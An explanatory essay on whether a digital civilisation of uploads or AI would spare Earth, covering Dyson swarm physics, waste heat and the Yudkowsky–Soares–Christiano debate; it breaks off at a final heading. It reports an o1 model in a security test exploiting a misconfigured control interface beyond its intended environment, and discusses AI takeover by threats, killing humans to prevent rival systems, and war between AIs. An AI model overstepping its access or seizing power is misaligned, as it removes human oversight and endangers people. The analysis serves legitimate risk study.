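# Whether a digital civilisation would disregard Earth and its biological inhabitants, and what could protect them

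## Digital minds and what they would need from Earth

A digital civilisation is a society in which minds that run as software make up most of the population and hold most of its wealth and power. None exists yet, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about what one would be like, including what would happen to people who still lived in human bodies on Earth, whether by choice or because they had no alternative. Some writers expect digital minds to destroy these biological humans, others expect the humans to retire comfortably, and there is a wide range of views in between.

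A digital mind may be an AI system, which engineers build and train, or an upload, which they would make by copying the structure of a particular human brain. The economist Robin Hanson, who has modelled an economy of uploads, calls them "ems", short for emulations. The word "mind" here covers software whether or not it has experiences. Whether it has them matters a great deal to how people ought to treat it, but less to whether people are safe from it, because software without experiences could still take over a power station.

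### Two routes to a digital mind

In the AI route, developers train a network on large amounts of text and other data, rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and the system's inclinations are whatever that process produces. Much of the data is human writing, so the system can discuss home, loyalty and children fluently, but this is weak evidence that it is attached to them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. The report calls such a model a simulation, because it matches outputs without reproducing what caused them. An emulation implements the same internal causes as the original brain, at some chosen level of biological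 detail, so it would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

An upload is an emulation of one person. To make one with the methods laboratories now use on animals, technicians would preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section. They would then trace each neuron through the images and build a working model from the map. They would also need recordings from living brains to tune the model, because wiring alone does not determine how strongly each neuron responds. The procedure destroys the brain, which is one reason to expect some people would stay biological even if uploading worked.

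If it did work, the upload would start out with its donor's memories, family ties and affections. For biological humans, this is the main difference between uploads and AI systems, which start with whatever attachments training gave them. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026), from a San Francisco brain emulation company, promises an upload with its owner's values, relationships and moral intuitions. It also lists "editable" among the advantages, but anyone who can edit a mind can remove its fondness for its biological relatives.

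80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* is more cautious. It says that an emulation would probably have motives like those of the original brain, but that these might not last in so strange an environment, and that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with. Emulations may also lose their personal ties to Earth. A first upload may have a living sister, but a copy of a copy, centuries of experience later, would have no sister on Earth and perhaps no memory of living there. 80,000 Hours also points out that uploads might be less intelligent than other forms of AI, so people could still go on to build those forms and face a second dangerous transition.

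### How far each route has come

AI is far ahead of brain uploading as a route to digital minds. As of late 2026, AI systems that converse and write software are ordinary commercial products, though none is yet a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Nobody has uploaded any animal. The largest complete brain map so far is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts it at over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and describes modelling a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, as out of reach. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

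Brain simulations have grown faster than the wiring maps they need. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 effort at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. The team had to guess the wiring from a coarse scan of one researcher's head, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it should have had. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a newer simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, but simulating more synapses does not produce an upload if nobody knows which neurons they should connect.

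In March 2026, Eon announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the company ran a simplified model of about 140,000 fly neurons in steps of 15 milliseconds, read a small, hand-picked set of those neurons as commands such as "turn left" or "groom", and passed the commands to a separate body model with its own pre-trained controllers for moving the legs. Biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her group at the University of Washington then connected the wiring of a 302-neuron worm to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between them, and this fly walked too. Reviewers of the group's paper, *The digital sphinx*, thought the challenge to Eon was justified but wanted a randomly wired network as a control, and one noted that worm circuits produce real rhythms that might help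 to drive legs. Eon's own head of engineering conceded in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the company's result was not a full copy of a fly. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an animal or a person has been copied, even if the digital person seems to love her grandchildren.

Forecasts for a human emulation run to decades. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) expects no fully functional, autonomous whole-brain model in the next ten years; *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a functional digital twin of the human brain on a twenty-year horizon; the Asimov Press essay gives "the next few decades". These are guesses by people in or near the field, and AI could prove them wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats brain emulation as a path independent of advances in machine learning,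 which seems too strong. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a map of the mouse brain would need $7–21 billion of human proofreading. Asimov Press now estimates about $100 million for the entire map, and one of the three reasons it gives for the lower cost is an AI tool that traces neurons. AI will most likely come before uploads, which would arrive sooner if the AI systems help.

### Copying, speed and physical needs

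Both kinds of digital mind share some properties that biological humans lack, and most of the later argument depends on them.

Software can be copied exactly, so a digital population grows as fast as someone can supply computers, while a human population is limited by the time that pregnancy and schooling take. Biological humans could therefore become a tiny minority even if none of them died. Each copy has the attitudes of the original as well as its skills. A disposition to look after biological humans, or to ignore them, could spread to billions of minds just because the most useful mind happened to have it.

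Digital minds could also run faster than people. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience almost three years in one calendar day. If a human parliament took a year to answer its proposal, the mind would experience a thousand-year wait. How fast digital minds could run is uncertain. Eon Systems cites transistors a billion times faster than neurons, but a computer needs a great many transistor operations to reproduce what one neuron does. The Fudan run was 120 times slower than real time. Doubling a mind's speed would also at least double the power it needs on the same kind of hardware, because it would do twice as much computing per second.

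How much computing each digital mind would need is disputed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the competence of a human brain in a brain-like way. Copying a particular brain could take much more. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. Multiplied by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, that comes to between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second, with 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. This extrapolation is crude, since human neurons differ from those of mice and nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Still, it suggests that uploads, the minds with human attachments, might need many times more computing than AI systems as able as a person, which would put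 uploads at a disadvantage if the two competed for hardware.

Every digital mind needs power, matter for its hardware, and some way to shed heat, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. It does not need breathable air, food or a mild climate. Many data centres use water for cooling, but other coolants also work, and in space a radiator can emit the heat as infrared light.

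Digital minds have no use for wheat fields or fisheries and could live anywhere that computers run, so they could leave Earth alone and expand elsewhere. But they would also lose little if Earth stopped being habitable, whereas a human government that wrecks the climate has to live in it. Both populations need sunlight, land for power plants and the planet's capacity to lose heat, and digital minds could want far more of these than Earth can give while keeping people alive. The extreme case is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of orbiting collectors that captures much or all of a star's light. One built around the Sun could block light that Earth now receives.

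### Five fates for biological humans

Digital minds might kill biological humans deliberately, because they saw them as a threat or a rival. They might also kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else, for example by capturing so much sunlight that people on Earth freeze. They could leave Earth intact but neglect its people, making decisions that shape life there without taking them into account, so that people gradually lose access to land, energy or medicine. Digital minds could also confine or enslave people, whether for labour, for study or to stop them from causing trouble. Finally, they could provide people with enough income, territory and protection to live well.

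"Disregard" covers killing as a side effect and neglect. Neither requires hatred, or even a decision about humans, so evidence that digital minds are not hostile does little to rule them out. The boundaries between possible fates are sometimes blurred. People who starve because energy has become too expensive die of neglect, though the outcome for them is the same as being killed. People who may not leave their territory are confined, even if it is well kept. The distinctions still matter because different fates require different safeguards. A rule that leaves a gap in a swarm of solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would prevent one kind of death by side effect, but it would not help a family that can no longer pay its rent.

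### Cost, willingness and constraint

Whether biological humans come to harm depends on how much a digital civilisation would have to give up to spare Earth, whether it would want to spare it, and what could constrain it if it did not. Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, which suggests that sparing it would require giving up little, but concluding that humans would survive also requires an assumption about what the digital minds want. People often conflate these questions, for instance by arguing that digital minds would surely leave Earth alone because it is so small.

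Let *c* be the share of its resources that a digital civilisation would forgo by sparing Earth, and *w* the largest share it would willingly give up for human survival. Without outside pressure, it spares Earth if *w* > *c*. If a law, a treaty or a rival power would make it lose a further share *b* for destroying Earth, the condition becomes *w* + *b* > *c*. A civilisation indifferent to human survival has a *w* of zero, so it would destroy Earth for even a trivial gain unless *b* were larger than that gain. If it cares slightly, *w* is tiny but above zero, and without *b* it spares Earth only if *c* is even smaller. The size of *c* also depends on what sparing Earth means, because leaving the planet physically intact and supporting its people in comfort would take different amounts of resources.

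Willingness is the hardest of these to settle by argument. In *What will happen to humanity after we upload our brains?*, Annalee Newitz and George Dvorsky debate whether uploads with an "insatiable need for computational power" would consume inhabited worlds. Newitz holds that minds so advanced would understand that this is wrong, and would either limit their own growth or not care. Dvorsky replies that they might consider it their highest moral duty, if they had concluded that creating as much life as possible matters most, and that the best way to do it is to rearrange matter into happy brains. He allows that they might leave some planets intact. Neither offers evidence, but Dvorsky's reply shows a gap in the hopeful view, because a mind can be ethical by its own standards and still have no special regard for the people already living on a planet. He also mentions a machine that carries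 out its goal without reflection, and an appeal to ethics would not influence such a machine.

The inequality treats a civilisation as one agent with one set of wishes, but no large society has been like that. With many factions, Earth survives only if every faction that could destroy it chooses not to or is prevented from doing so. A majority that is fond of humans can protect them from a careless minority with its own fleet of solar collectors only if it can enforce a rule against harming them. Constraint therefore matters even if most digital minds wish humans well. Biological humans would struggle to impose it themselves, because the minds they would need to restrain could outnumber them and think through a year's worth of countermoves in a few hours.

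## A Dyson swarm and what it would do to Earth

How much a digital civilisation would give up by sparing Earth depends on how much energy it wants and where it collects it. A small one could run on Earth's power stations, alongside people, but a large one would have to leave because its computers would overheat the planet. The obvious place to go is nearer the Sun, which gives off about two billion times as much power as Earth receives. A Dyson swarm built there would lie between the Sun and Earth.

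### Why a large digital economy would move off Earth

A power station can avoid emitting carbon dioxide, but the machines it powers still give off heat, and the only way for a planet to get rid of extra heat is to become warmer and radiate more into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much warmer. A planet's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so if machines add heat equal to a fraction *q* of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the warming is

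Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + *q*)^(1/4) − 1]

where *T*₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 K or 15 °C. For *q* = 1%, the formula gives about 0.7 K. It leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, so the true figure is probably higher. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on the waste heat projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 K of warming, against 0.44–0.54 K in a climate simulation.

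Waste heat has little effect on Earth's climate so far, adding 0.04 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, compared with 2.7 from human greenhouse gases. Energy use would have to grow about sixtyfold to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, which would take two centuries at the 2% annual growth typical of the industrial era. If digital minds doubled the economy's energy use every year, it would take six years. After nine doublings the warming would be 6 K, and biodiversity could collapse worldwide, according to ecological models that Balbi and Lingam cite. After twelve, the warming would be about 42 K, and Earth would begin to lose its oceans.

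Solar panels on the ground would cause less warming, because much of the sunlight they absorb would have heated the ground anyway. But even perfect panels over the whole planet would yield only 1.7 × 10^17 watts and would leave no room for forests or farms.

Space has more sunlight and far more room for radiators. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has about 80 million times the surface area of Earth. Businesses are already interested in moving computers off the planet, though for now only into orbit around it. In January 2026 SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million satellites as solar-powered data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that the company cited growing data demand from AI. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing the project as a "first step" towards a civilisation that can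 harness the Sun's full power.

### Dismantling Mercury

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the best-known timetable for building a complete swarm. It argues that a civilisation could send probes to every reachable galaxy using about six hours of the Sun's output, and proposes the swarm as a way to capture that output.

The design starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories turn half of the material into thin mirrors, which orbit the Sun at roughly Mercury's distance and focus its light onto heat engines or solar cells. These generators beam energy back to Mercury to power more mining. Half of the planet's mass would cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance with 3.9 kilograms of mirror per square metre, equivalent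 to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors. On these assumptions, each square metre of collector supplies enough power in a year to lift the raw material for about 130 more. The five-year delay is the only reason growth is slower than this figure suggests. Once growth is steady, capacity doubles every eight or nine months (calculated from their figures). Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years.

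The same doubling determines when Earth would go dark. Collectors take five years to reach their places, so they would cover less than 1% of the sphere when the last of Mercury was launched. People on Earth might notice that Mercury was gone, but the Sun would look normal. Nearly all the sunlight would disappear over the next five years, most of it in the final two, because the last doubling takes the coverage from half to complete. By the time crops began to suffer, there would be little time left to object. Some light might still get through, because the mirrors have enough area to cover the sphere only if none overlap. If they were scattered at random, about 37% of the sunlight would pass between them.

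Physics determines the energy needed to take Mercury apart, 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and the amount of sunlight available there, but the speed depends on assumptions about machines that nobody has built. If processing took fifty years per batch instead of five, the project would take over two centuries. Heat is also a problem, which Armstrong and Sandberg touch on when they mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core. Most of the lifting happens within four years, and if only 1% of the lifting energy turned into heat at the surface, Mercury would reach about 2,400 K, well above the melting point of iron (arithmetic). The builders would need extremely efficient launchers, enormous radiators or more time, so 31 years looks optimistic even for a superintelligence.

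Other engineers expect far slower progress. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes a swarm based around Mars that would produce 18.35 terawatts within fifty years, as much power as humanity used in 2019. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would produce about seven trillion times as much. A slower schedule would give people more time to notice and respond, but the finished swarm would block just as much sunlight.

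### What would happen to life on Earth

A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would stop photosynthesis. Harvests would fail within a season, wild plants and ocean algae would die, and most animals would starve. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI enclosing the Sun would kill people without having to attack them.

Whether the biosphere would freeze, as Soares expects, depends on what the swarm does with its heat. Energy that the collectors absorb eventually leaves as infrared radiation, unless the civilisation stores it or sends it away in some other form. If the swarm used all the energy locally and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but as infrared instead of daylight. If a third of the energy went elsewhere, for instance into launching starships, the balance used above gives an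 average temperature of about −13 °C. This estimate is crude because it assumes that Earth absorbs infrared as well as it absorbs sunlight, whereas the atmosphere would stop much of the infrared high above the ground. If the swarm aimed all its heat away from Earth, the planet's internal heat would keep the surface at only about −240 °C, though the oceans would take centuries to freeze through. People with nuclear reactors and indoor farms might survive some of these scenarios, but forests and fisheries would not.

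### The price of leaving Earth its sunlight

According to Semiz and Ogur (2015), Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10^17 watts of the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26, or about 0.45 billionths of the total. This is the right figure for the light that Earth uses, but a swarm would have to leave a much larger opening to deliver it. Writers who think that a swarm would lose little energy by sparing Earth usually have in mind a fraction like the one Earth intercepts.

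An opening that covered only 4.5 × 10^-10 of a sphere at Mercury's distance would have a radius of about 2,500 km. Someone looking through it from Earth would see only a speck of the Sun, because the Sun appears as a disc rather than a point. To let through full daylight, the opening must be wide enough for every straight line from the Sun's face to Earth. These lines fill a tapering tube with a radius of 696,000 km at the Sun and 6,400 km at Earth. At Mercury's distance, 39% of the way from the Sun to Earth, the tube's radius is about 429,000 km, more than the distance from Earth to the Moon. An opening of that size takes up 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, or one part in 73,000. These figures, and the others in this part, are calculated from standard sizes and distances.

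Most of the light that passed through the opening would miss Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it. They would need to be large, because the light would spread to about 27 times the area of the opening by the time it reached Earth's distance. With these extra collectors, a civilisation could cut the fraction of the Sun's light it lost from 1.4 × 10^-5 towards 4.5 × 10^-10.

The opening also has to follow Earth around the Sun. No choice of orbits would keep it clear of collectors, because every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane that passes through the Sun, and so crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per circuit. Collectors would have to turn edge-on as they passed in front of Earth, or steer around the opening. A collector on a steeply tilted orbit would take about five hours to cross the opening, but on most circuits it would miss the opening because Earth would be elsewhere.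 Averaged over the whole swarm, each collector would lose under two minutes of work per 88-day orbit. Even if every collector lost this time from the start, this would delay the dismantling of Mercury by less than an hour.

Daylight on Earth would then depend on maintaining the swarm. A broken collector would keep crossing in front of Earth, and if enough failed and nobody replaced or removed them, Earth would gradually receive less sunlight. Legal protection for Earth's sunlight, discussed in a later section, would have to cover the swarm's upkeep as well as its design.

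Leaving an opening for sunlight would not protect Earth if the rest of the swarm radiated its heat evenly. Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap and about the same amount of power again as infrared from the surrounding collectors. In the balance equation, doubling the incoming power raises Earth's average temperature by about 54 K, which is past the point where Earth would start to lose its oceans. The builders would also have to point their radiators away from Earth or put up a shield. A ring-shaped shield 1.5 million km from Earth, with a hole in the middle for sunlight, would need only about 3 × 10^-5 of the swarm's area. That would add little to the construction, but the builders would still have to decide to do it.

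Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares beneath his post, compares such fractions to money, with a trillionth of humanity's resources being about $100 a year. On that scale, sparing the light that falls on Earth would be like humanity as a whole spending $45,000 a year, and leaving a simple opening in the swarm would be like spending $1.4 billion. Christiano guesses that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. The light that falls on Earth is within that range. The simple opening is over ten thousand times above the top of it, so his estimate requires either careful engineering or a swarm that captures less sunlight.

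Besides sunlight, Earth has fuel and rock that a digital civilisation could use. Soares points out that the biosphere is fuel, and recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning every living thing would give as much energy as a completed swarm delivers in a thousandth of a second. That might tempt a young civilisation short of power, but it would be worthless to an old one. Earth's rock is more valuable because the planet makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. A civilisation that wanted rock and metal for computers would therefore give up far more by keeping Earth intact than by letting sunlight reach it. The swarm itself doesn't need this material, since half of Mercury is enough. A civilisation would lose very little by sparing Earth if the scarce resource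 is light, but it could lose a substantial amount for a time if the scarce resource is easily mined rock. The next section considers whether a superintelligence would accept even the very small loss.

### Collectors beyond Earth's orbit

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) examines a Dyson sphere built from solar cells, which work poorly when hot. A sphere the size of Earth's orbit would run at about 400 K. Peters concludes that only a larger sphere could keep the cells cool enough while leaving life on Earth a chance of surviving.

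A swarm outside Earth's orbit would still heat the planet, because Earth would absorb infrared from the warm panels on top of the usual sunlight. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete swarm would warm Earth by 140 K, to an average of about 155 °C. As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, near the inner edge of the asteroid belt. It would collect 4% of the Sun's power, or 1.56 × 10^25 watts, and warm Earth by less than 3 K. pv magazine reports that the panels would cover 22% of the sphere.

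Three degrees is about as much warming as the world is now heading for. Peters thinks a swarm of this kind would require people to control the planet's temperature artificially. The last line of the pv magazine article omits this condition and says that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life.

The partial swarm is also a poor choice for its owners. It yields about an eighth as much usable power as Armstrong and Sandberg's design, and it needs thirty times as much collector area for each watt of sunlight, because a sphere at that distance has thirty times the area of one at Mercury's. The swarm would need 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon, which is more than Mercury could supply. Armstrong and Sandberg put the planet at 30% silicate, or about 10^23 kg, and less than half of that silicate is silicon. The builders would have to mine at least one other rocky world, and Earth is the largest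 of them. A civilisation that wanted the most power soonest would build close to the Sun, where Earth's daylight would depend on the opening.

### The earlier danger from industry on Earth

Earth could become uninhabitable before any of a Dyson swarm was launched. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth wrecking the climate is a much more important concern than the swarm, and a more plausible one. Digital minds would start by expanding the mines, factories and power stations that already exist on Earth. If they burned fossil fuels, greenhouse warming would arrive long before waste heat became serious, since the greenhouse effect of human emissions is now almost seventy times as strong as waste heat. Even with clean energy, waste heat could warm the planet by 6 K after nine doublings of energy use. Pollution would be another danger, since machines do not need clean air or fertile soil.

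Christiano expects that keeping Earth livable would delay the civilisation's growth by closer to a month than a year, and says people who expect AI to develop even more suddenly should expect a delay of hours or days. This is a guess about an economy that doesn't exist, and Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions suggest a longer delay if growth on Earth had to stop early. Calculating from those assumptions, the first square kilometre of panels would provide about 3 gigawatts, the output of three large nuclear reactors, and growing from there to the power humanity uses today would take roughly a decade. Christiano's month is more plausible if the civilisation could send far more equipment at the start, which it could build on Earth while its waste heat was still well under 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

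Nothing in physics rules that out. Earth can support several more doublings of energy use without dangerous waste heat, as long as the energy is clean and the growth then moves elsewhere. But a civilisation that moved its industry away on this schedule would have to slow down just when it was growing fastest. Christiano points out that if several AI systems were fighting one another, one of them could gain a much larger share of everything from a lead of a few days, and even a month's delay would then be a serious disadvantage.

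## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would spare Earth

People who want AI developed as fast as possible often argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for Earth and would leave it alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejects this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He agrees that Earth is a tiny fraction of what a superintelligence could have, but objects that people do not buy things just because they are cheap.

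### The billionaire and the $77

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion when Yudkowsky was writing, is $77. Arnault doesn't send people $77 just because he can afford to, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise wouldn't spare Earth its sunlight just because the loss would be small.

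Yudkowsky is making a narrow point about minds in general, which is that being rich is no reason to spend money on something that doesn't interest you. Arnault might still give some money away. Giving at random would not help much either. If Arnault gave $77 to one randomly chosen purpose after another, he would run out of money after about two billion, and there are far more possible purposes than that. In the earlier notation, *c* is tiny but *w* is zero, so the superintelligence would not spare Earth.

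The $77 figure assumes that a swarm would lose only the light that falls on Earth. A simple opening at Mercury's distance would take up 1/73,000 of the swarm, equivalent to $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune. With either figure, the argument succeeds against the claim that Earth is safe because space is large, since an indifferent civilisation would have no reason to leave an opening, even if it had no wish to harm Earth. The comparison does not show that a superintelligence would be indifferent, and Yudkowsky argues for that separately.

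### Whether people could pay for their sunlight

Yudkowsky compares trading with a superintelligence for sunlight to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth $77 to Arnault, he would refuse because he could buy the same one elsewhere for less. Humans would have to offer something that a superintelligence could not get with fewer resources without them.

A common reply uses the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

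| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries end up with 30 of each and have worked less, even though Freedonia is faster at making both.

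The law compares trading with not trading, but not with taking the other side's resources. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26, so if seizing Sylvania's farmland would save it two hours, it would do better to seize the land. The law also assumes that workers survive however little their work is worth. Horses could still pull carts after cars became common, but many were slaughtered because their work was worth less than their hay. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas, where the land could be worth more to the newcomers than the labour of the people living on it.

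A rough calculation shows how people could end up like the horses. A human body uses about 100 watts. Crops turn at most about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into food, so feeding one person takes at least 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same land would turn that light into about 2 kilowatts of electricity. A superintelligence would gain by trading with the person only if their work was worth more to it than anything it could do with 2 kilowatts, or if it would lose a lot by taking the land. At first it might well lose a lot, because AI systems would still need people to run power stations and chip factories. Some economists and lawyers hope that if AI had legal rights, it would still have a lot to lose later on.

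### Why some systems would take all the energy they could get

An AI content with a few gigawatts would never block the Sun, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on at least one superintelligence wanting far more. He expects this because of what developers reward. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another.

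Yudkowsky's example of where this leads is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In one security test, the model had to break into a program on another machine and read some hidden text. A fault in the test system had stopped the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface for the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. OpenAI had rewarded o1 for chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught it to notice errors and try other approaches. Yudkowsky thinks that training on harder problems will produce more of this persistence. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn because doing so follows from its search for winning positions, not because it cares about pawns. A version that occasionally let you have a pawn would be more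 complicated to build.

This is good evidence that training can make AI systems resourceful, but weaker evidence that they will have unlimited wants. The task that o1 pursued stubbornly had an end, and Stockfish does not try to acquire more computers. Yudkowsky also gives two technical arguments for unlimited wants. A lazy AI might build an energetic one, since that could be the easiest way to get its work done. And if training gives an AI a hundred goals, there is probably at least one that it can always achieve slightly better with more energy. The second argument seems stronger, because a single open-ended goal would be enough and nobody knows how to check that a trained network has none.

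### People as a possible source of rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds a reason for a superintelligence to kill people even if their land and sunlight were worthless to it. Humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring billions of people trying to evade detection, or making every power plant and factory safe against whatever they built next.

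The danger from humans would shrink as the AI grew stronger. Building a superintelligence takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and a system that controlled both could prevent a second project without killing anyone. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on Soares's post suggests assigning several superintelligent police officers to every person, and says this would still take far less than a trillionth of the civilisation's resources. That would keep people alive but give them very little freedom. Soares's argument is more worrying for the period just after a takeover, when the AI might not yet have secured the chip factories and people could still fight back.

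### How much a slight preference could achieve

Christiano's main reply is that Soares should have estimated how much an AI would gain by killing humans. If the gain is only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, as Christiano guesses, a very weak preference for keeping humans alive, or for killing them, would decide the outcome. He thinks the argument should be about whether AI systems would care at all, and he finds it hard to be confident that they would not. Humans collectively spend more than a trillionth of their resources on the environment and on honouring gods whom most people do not believe in. An AI's preferences may be just as messy, and humans would have created it.

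Whether a weak preference would be enough depends on how much the AI values additional resources once it has a lot. Suppose it controls *R* units of resources, attaches a fixed value of *s* points to human survival, and would lose a share *c* of its resources by sparing people. If each unit is worth one point to it, however many it already has, it would lose *cR* points by sparing people and would do so only if *s* > *cR*. As its resources grow, *cR* rises and *s* stays the same, so a preference strong enough to save humanity when the AI controlled one solar system might be too weak once it could reach billions of galaxies. Even if sparing people took only a billionth of its resources, that could then be several galaxies, and the AI would have to value eight billion people more than all of them.

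The result can be very different if the AI values additional resources less as it gains more. Suppose that each doubling is worth the same amount to it, so that the value of *R* is ln *R*. Giving up the share *c* then lowers that value by −ln(1 − *c*), which is almost exactly *c* when *c* is small. The AI spares people if *s* > *c*, however large *R* is. Human spending is closer to this pattern, which is why rich people spend money on causes that they would not have gone hungry for. Christiano's comparison with human generosity works if AI systems value resources in a similar way, but nobody knows whether they will.

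### Three likelier causes of death

Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, but he thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause than three others.

He considers war between powerful AI systems the most likely. A lead of a few days could decide a war, though it matters little to a whole civilisation (see the previous section). Even an AI fond of humans might strip their farmland for energy if it expected to lose the war otherwise. Soares disagrees, because he expects one system to gain a decisive advantage too quickly for a long struggle over resources. If so, human survival would depend only on that system's preferences.

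An AI might also seize power while it was still fairly weak. It could threaten people into backing down and carry out some of the threats, or it could find that killing them was the only way to stop them resisting. A superintelligence could be gentle without risking defeat, but a system that expected to lose if it waited might not have that option.

Lastly, an AI might care about something that conflicts with human life on Earth. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to it, or dislike people. The size of space would not protect humans in these cases, because the AI would not accept another planet instead or would not wait for one.

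A strong preference also might not address the first two causes. People who care a great deal about civilians still kill them in wars. Protection against these two causes would have to come earlier, from preventing arms races between AI systems or a takeover altogether.

### Caring about something other than actual people

Soares accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but he doubts that this would save the people alive now. Humans who want to preserve nature would probably change it if they could, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI with an interest in humans might likewise replace them with a version that suited it better, and Soares counts that as killing them.

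He and Yudkowsky develop this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that wants "free people getting what they want" and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. The AI might grant every wish within an energy budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. Or it might scan everyone's brain and leave the uploads in a simulation, where the first person to master the system became a permanent dictator. They offer these scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts, and they guess that AI systems will not pick up such preferences at all.

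The examples show that "caring about humans" covers many different goals, but they don't show how likely each one is. An AI that wanted people to get what they want could ask them, and few would ask to have their minds edited or their planet given to worms. It could notice their objections without a complete theory of what is good for humans. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that systems trained on human culture may learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such a system would not create humans if there were none, but it would respect the boundaries of those who already existed. That seems a more natural goal than several on Soares and Yudkowsky's list, and it would suit people who wanted to go on living as they do.

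Respecting people's boundaries is harder than not attacking them, because a civilisation can destroy a habitat without entering it. A superintelligence would have to treat daylight and climate as belonging to Earth's inhabitants. Tests give some indication of current models' values, but a superintelligence might be very different.

The book takes a firmer line than Soares did in his exchange with Christiano. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, gives two main answers to people who hope AI would keep humans around: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

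### Estimates of how many people would die

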